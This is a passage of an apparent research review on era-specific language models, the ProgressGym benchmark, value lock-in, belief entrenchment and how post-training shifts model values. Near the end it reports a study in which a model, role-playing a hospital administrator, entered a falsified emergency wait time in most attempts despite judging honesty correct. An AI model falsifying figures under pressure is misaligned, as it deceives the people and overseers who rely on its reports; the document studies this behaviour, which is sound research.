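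The curved forecast with DPO had the best result on PG-Coevolve, at 38.959. Training on current answers with RLHF came close, at 38.645. Both forecasting methods failed to finish this task with RLHF because they destroyed the model's ability to follow instructions.

The same kind of breakdown probably explains the lowest scores in the table. On the first two tasks, a round in which the AI stops giving meaningful answers counts as zero, so a score of 0.584 reflects the model's breakdown more than its values. Training does change ProgressGym scores, but the scores can't show whether it changed the model's values or reduced its ability.

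With DPO, which was more stable, forecasting didn't help on PG-Follow or PG-Predict. Even on PG-Predict, which rewards foresight, the AI scored highest when it trained only on each century's current answers. On PG-Coevolve, training on current answers scored 36.650. The curved forecast beat that, but the straight-line forecast scored slightly lower, at 36.538. These differences are small and don't consistently favour forecasting, so they are weak evidence that the century models contain a trend the forecasts can pick up. The best PG-Follow score, 7.034, corresponds to an average cosine of 0.88, but the results include no score for an AI that never updates, and the two-century example shows that such an AI might also score high.

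Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and "far from conclusive". They ran the benchmark only with the 8-billion-parameter models.

### What the century models learned from

ProgressGym scores are reliable only if the century models are. These models are tuned versions of a modern model, and the dictionary test by Fittschen and colleagues showed that such models tend to keep modern knowledge. Qiu and colleagues also cleaned the historical texts with another modern model, Mistral-7B, which they instructed to correct scanning errors, remove later editors' notes and translate old or foreign wording into modern English. Many of the words used to train the "thirteenth-century" model therefore came from a modern one. One of their sample texts, dated 1269, is a modern English account of Saint Francis that still opens with a transcriber's note.

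The output can sound modern too. The researchers asked two of the larger models about the relation between God and the King. The twenty-first-century model answered that it depends on the cultural and religious context. The thirteenth-century model answered that God is the ultimate ruler, but that "in many monarchies" people often consider the King to be appointed by God. A medieval subject would hardly have used this phrasing, which reads like an encyclopaedia's description of the belief.

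The mix of sources changes from century to century, which could easily look like moral change. According to the conference version of *ProgressGym*, Project Gutenberg is the only source that reaches back before 1473, and it supplied just 3,130 documents for the whole period up to 2011. A collection of legal texts that begins in 1710 makes up about 69% of the corpus by length. Religion scores for the texts themselves peaked in the sixteenth century and fell steeply after the seventeenth, which the researchers connect with the Reformation and the Enlightenment. Part of the fall may have come from legal texts replacing religious ones in the corpus.

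Qiu and colleagues list the changing mix of sources as a limitation and suggest reweighting the texts. They also acknowledge that their models seem limited in how well they reflect historical trends, and they trained a second set to improve on this. In the original set, worldviews became less similar as the centuries got further apart, but moral foundations stayed highly similar throughout. The researchers suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable. That may be true, but the models' shared modern base could also explain the similarity, as with the period versions of BERT.

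Even perfect century models would provide only nine data points from one history. A straight-line forecast needs two of them and a curved one needs three, which leaves very few chances to check whether a forecasting rule works in general. Qiu and colleagues recognise that there is only one human history and propose adding realistic synthetic ones. But creating these would require a theory of how values change, which the benchmark is supposed to help discover.

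### Whether later values are better values

An AI that followed eighteenth-century values perfectly would get full marks on PG-Follow, but it would presumably tolerate slavery. Qiu and colleagues answer that following is only a prerequisite that keeps an AI from falling too far behind, and that by itself it would still reinforce the status quo. PG-Predict and PG-Coevolve are meant to measure progress, so the moral case for the benchmark depends on them.

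Both tasks reward resemblance to later centuries, which makes sense only if later values are generally better. The researchers describe their approach as "strictly value-neutral", with no prior assumption about the direction of progress. The approach is neutral about content, since the scoring formula doesn't include a judgment that slavery is wrong, but it favors later values whatever they are, which is itself a moral assumption.

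Values can change for reasons that have nothing to do with moral insight. Daryani and colleagues cite research showing that several former Soviet states moved back towards traditional and survival values after the economic collapse of the early 1990s. Century-long steps would smooth out a reversal this short, but some last longer. The Atlantic slave trade grew enormously between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries. An AI that started in the sixteenth century and correctly predicted European opinion two centuries later might have had to become more accepting of the trade.

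In the funding proposal *Moral Progress in AI to Prevent Premature Value Lock-in*, Qiu defends the assumption directly, writing that human values have undergone "huge, continual progress over the past millennium". Qiu also argues, more modestly, that an imperfect method of progress alignment only has to do better than permanent lock-in, which Qiu considers at least as bad as extinction. This is a good reason to study the problem but a weaker reason to trust the score, because deciding whether an AI has done better than lock-in requires a standard other than the date.

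*Moral Teleology*, a book-length philosophical theory of moral progress, argues that certain mechanisms consistently drive societies towards moral improvement. If so, later values would tend to be better. But according to the book, the pressure for improvement is strongest under the right combination of mechanisms and institutions, so a benchmark would need to check for these as well as for the century.

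Extrapolation also can't produce a moral idea that nobody has had yet. Qiu and colleagues accept this, and add that new concepts seem to have been a primary force in past moral progress. A vector with 19 fixed dimensions has no dimension for such a concept. The slides for PKU-Alignment's *ProgressGym* suggest combining historical data with AI-assisted moral philosophy. They propose some measure of moral progress as the reward, but leave open the central question of which measure to use.

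### Lock-in research after ProgressGym

The group's later work has moved away from asking which century a model resembles. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study how people and an AI might entrench each other's beliefs. In their mathematical model, one AI learns from everyone's opinions and reports a combined view, which each person treats as independent evidence. It isn't independent, because it already includes that person's own opinion. People therefore count their own views twice, the AI learns the strengthened views, and the cycle repeats. The group ends up confident in a false belief if

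$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

where $N-1$ is the number of people, $\lambda_1$ is the AI's trust in each person and $\lambda_2$ is each person's trust in the AI. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in both directions is enough. The model concerns a quantity with a true value, however, so applying it to moral beliefs takes a further step.

In a simulation, 100 copies of a small OpenAI model repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions. On each of four political and social topics, the group converged near one end of the opinion scale. The researchers had told the copies how much to trust the authority, so the simulation shows one way opinions could converge, but not how often this happens among people.

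They looked for signs of it in WildChat, a year of dated conversations between real users and OpenAI's chatbots. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in messages fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. When the researchers followed the most active individual users and controlled for other influences, all six versions of the analysis pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They describe the evidence as preliminary.

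Measuring variety of opinion avoids having to decide which period was right, but it assumes that losing variety is bad. A society that stops defending slavery loses some variety of opinion, and few people would want an evaluation to count that as a failure.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test how a model changes its mind. If it reasons well, nobody should be able to predict the direction of the change from its starting opinion alone. The researchers fit

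$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, b_{\text{before}} + \varepsilon$$

where $b$ is the model's expressed confidence in a claim. The score is $\beta_1$, which should be zero. Suppose a model's confidence rises from 0.8 to 0.9 on one claim and falls from 0.2 to 0.1 on another. Then $\beta_1$ is about 0.33, because the model has moved further in the direction it already leaned. The researchers call this belief entrenchment and found it to be widespread, including on value-laden questions from an online debating forum.

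The score provides a target without ranking any century's values, which is an advantage over ProgressGym. Higher scores also went with less accurate answers, but the researchers could check this only on questions that have a correct answer, such as forecasts. For moral questions the link is still an assumption, and a model could have a perfect score while holding terrible values.

### Narrower uses that work better

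Era probes can be useful in alignment work even if nobody thinks a model should hold a particular century's values. One use is to find which period a model's answers resemble when the prompt gives no date. If developers want the model to describe present-day opinion, they can check its answers against a recent survey. But this only tests factual accuracy, and the lag behind present-day opinion measured so far is modest and partly an artefact of the method. Nobody has tested whether the lag predicts how a model treats its users. Developers could track it before and after a round of training, but the existing studies compare finished models.

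Surveys provide a better target for probes that test whether a model treats a changing society as fixed, because they record both where opinion stood and how far it moved. Canadian attitudes to abortion shifted markedly between 1999 and 2022, but the version of Llama that Saha and colleagues tested gave similar answers for both years. Daryani and colleagues point out that treating a society as unchanging can encourage people to see its current traits as part of its nature. The probe is also fairly close to real use, because users do ask chatbots what people in other countries think. But they usually want a description rather than a table of percentages, so researchers would still have to check that the same error appears in ordinary answers. Here too, no one has tested whether the score responds to training.

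Era probes might be most useful for checking whether post-training overrides the values in the training text. This use requires probes that are sensitive to training, and research on present-day models suggests that there are changes to detect. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models already have distinct representations of the five moral foundations before post-training, which then changes them in ways that differ between model families. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) finds that post-training concentrates a model's values in a narrower range and shifts them in a direction that varies by model.

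In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the change by asking models 550 value-laden questions at many points during post-training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. When a small Llama model trained on real chatbot conversations, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training. The same model trained on a set of synthetic instructions barely became more neutral, but its share of supportive answers rose by 15 points. Later preference training usually changed answers much less, although one method raised support on climate change questions by 27 points.

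Nobody seems to have run this test on a pre-cutoff model. Luo and colleagues kept TypewriterLM's post-training light to limit drift from the historical text, but they evaluated its abilities and its cutoff, not its values. Talkie and its web-trained twin would suit the experiment well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base version of Talkie approves of working wives 10% of the time and the base version of its twin 80%, and that after identical post-training the figures are 70% and 85%. The gap has shrunk from 70 points to 15, so post-training has removed most of the difference that came from the text. Developers could learn from this how much the choice of training text still matters after post-training, but not whether 85% is the right level or how either model would act.

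### Knowing values and acting on them

A present-day model can recite the attitudes of 1936 without sharing them, as a historian can. It is harder to tell whether the values a model expresses as its own predict its behavior.

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten leading models a standard questionnaire on ten basic human values and 3,000 real dilemmas from Reddit, in which each possible action expressed a different value. The models' questionnaire scores correlated with their choices at only 0.32. The correlation for 47 human participants was 0.41, so humans show a gap too. Both correlations are imprecise because each covers just ten values, and choosing an action from a list is still quite different from taking it.

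In the same study, four of the models picked the action that expressed a named value with an average accuracy of 88.7%. They did slightly worse when answering as a person who held that value, with Gemini's accuracy falling by 3.9 points on average. Year prompting, such as asking a model to answer as an American of 1936, might therefore reveal a little less than asking it what such a person would have chosen.

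Letting a model reason first doesn't reliably make what it writes match its stated values. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated values with the dialogue they wrote for 4,941 scenarios, and found that the two often diverged even after explicit reasoning. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue helped more than intervening in the reasoning.

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports the most carefully controlled test. In one scenario, a hospital will earn a bonus that protects several jobs if its average emergency wait is under 30 minutes, but the true average is 38. When asked what the administrator should do, the open model OLMo-3 consistently chose to enter the true figure, but when it played the administrator, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts. Across the scenarios that passed the study's checks, OLMo-3 acted against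 its own judgment about one time in five, more often than in matching scenarios without the pressure.

Some of this gap probably arises because the model could reason before judging but had to act by giving a single letter. Its choices moved towards its own judgement when it first reasoned about the stakes. A comparison of two models built on the same Llama 3.1 base matters more for era probes. Meta's version had the gap, while Tulu 3, which another organisation post-trained, showed no detectable gap. Both models learned from identical pretraining text, so that text can't by itself determine whether a model acts on its moral judgement. A probe of a base model like Talkie measures the model before post-training.

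Value scores can still predict behaviour in some cases. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) ranked the values of 28 present-day models by their choices in dilemmas and compared the rankings with HarmBench, a separate test of harmful behaviour. Models that prioritised truthfulness, respect and privacy tended to be safer, with correlations of at least 0.40. Models that prioritised care tended to be less safe, with a correlation of −0.48 or stronger. With 28 models, 0.40 is only just statistically significant, and the study tested many values. But the result for care is a useful warning, because few people would have guessed it. Someone who found that care had risen over the centuries might conclude that recent text makes models safer, when it could make them less safe.

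No published study has linked an era probe to behaviour in this way. Researchers could adapt Reblitz-Richardson's design by asking a model whether an employer should reject a married woman because her husband earns enough, and separately having it choose between her and another applicant. A matching scenario without the husband would show how much mentioning him affected the choice. Talkie follows instructions too poorly for a complicated version, so the period-tuned Llama models would be a more practical place to start.
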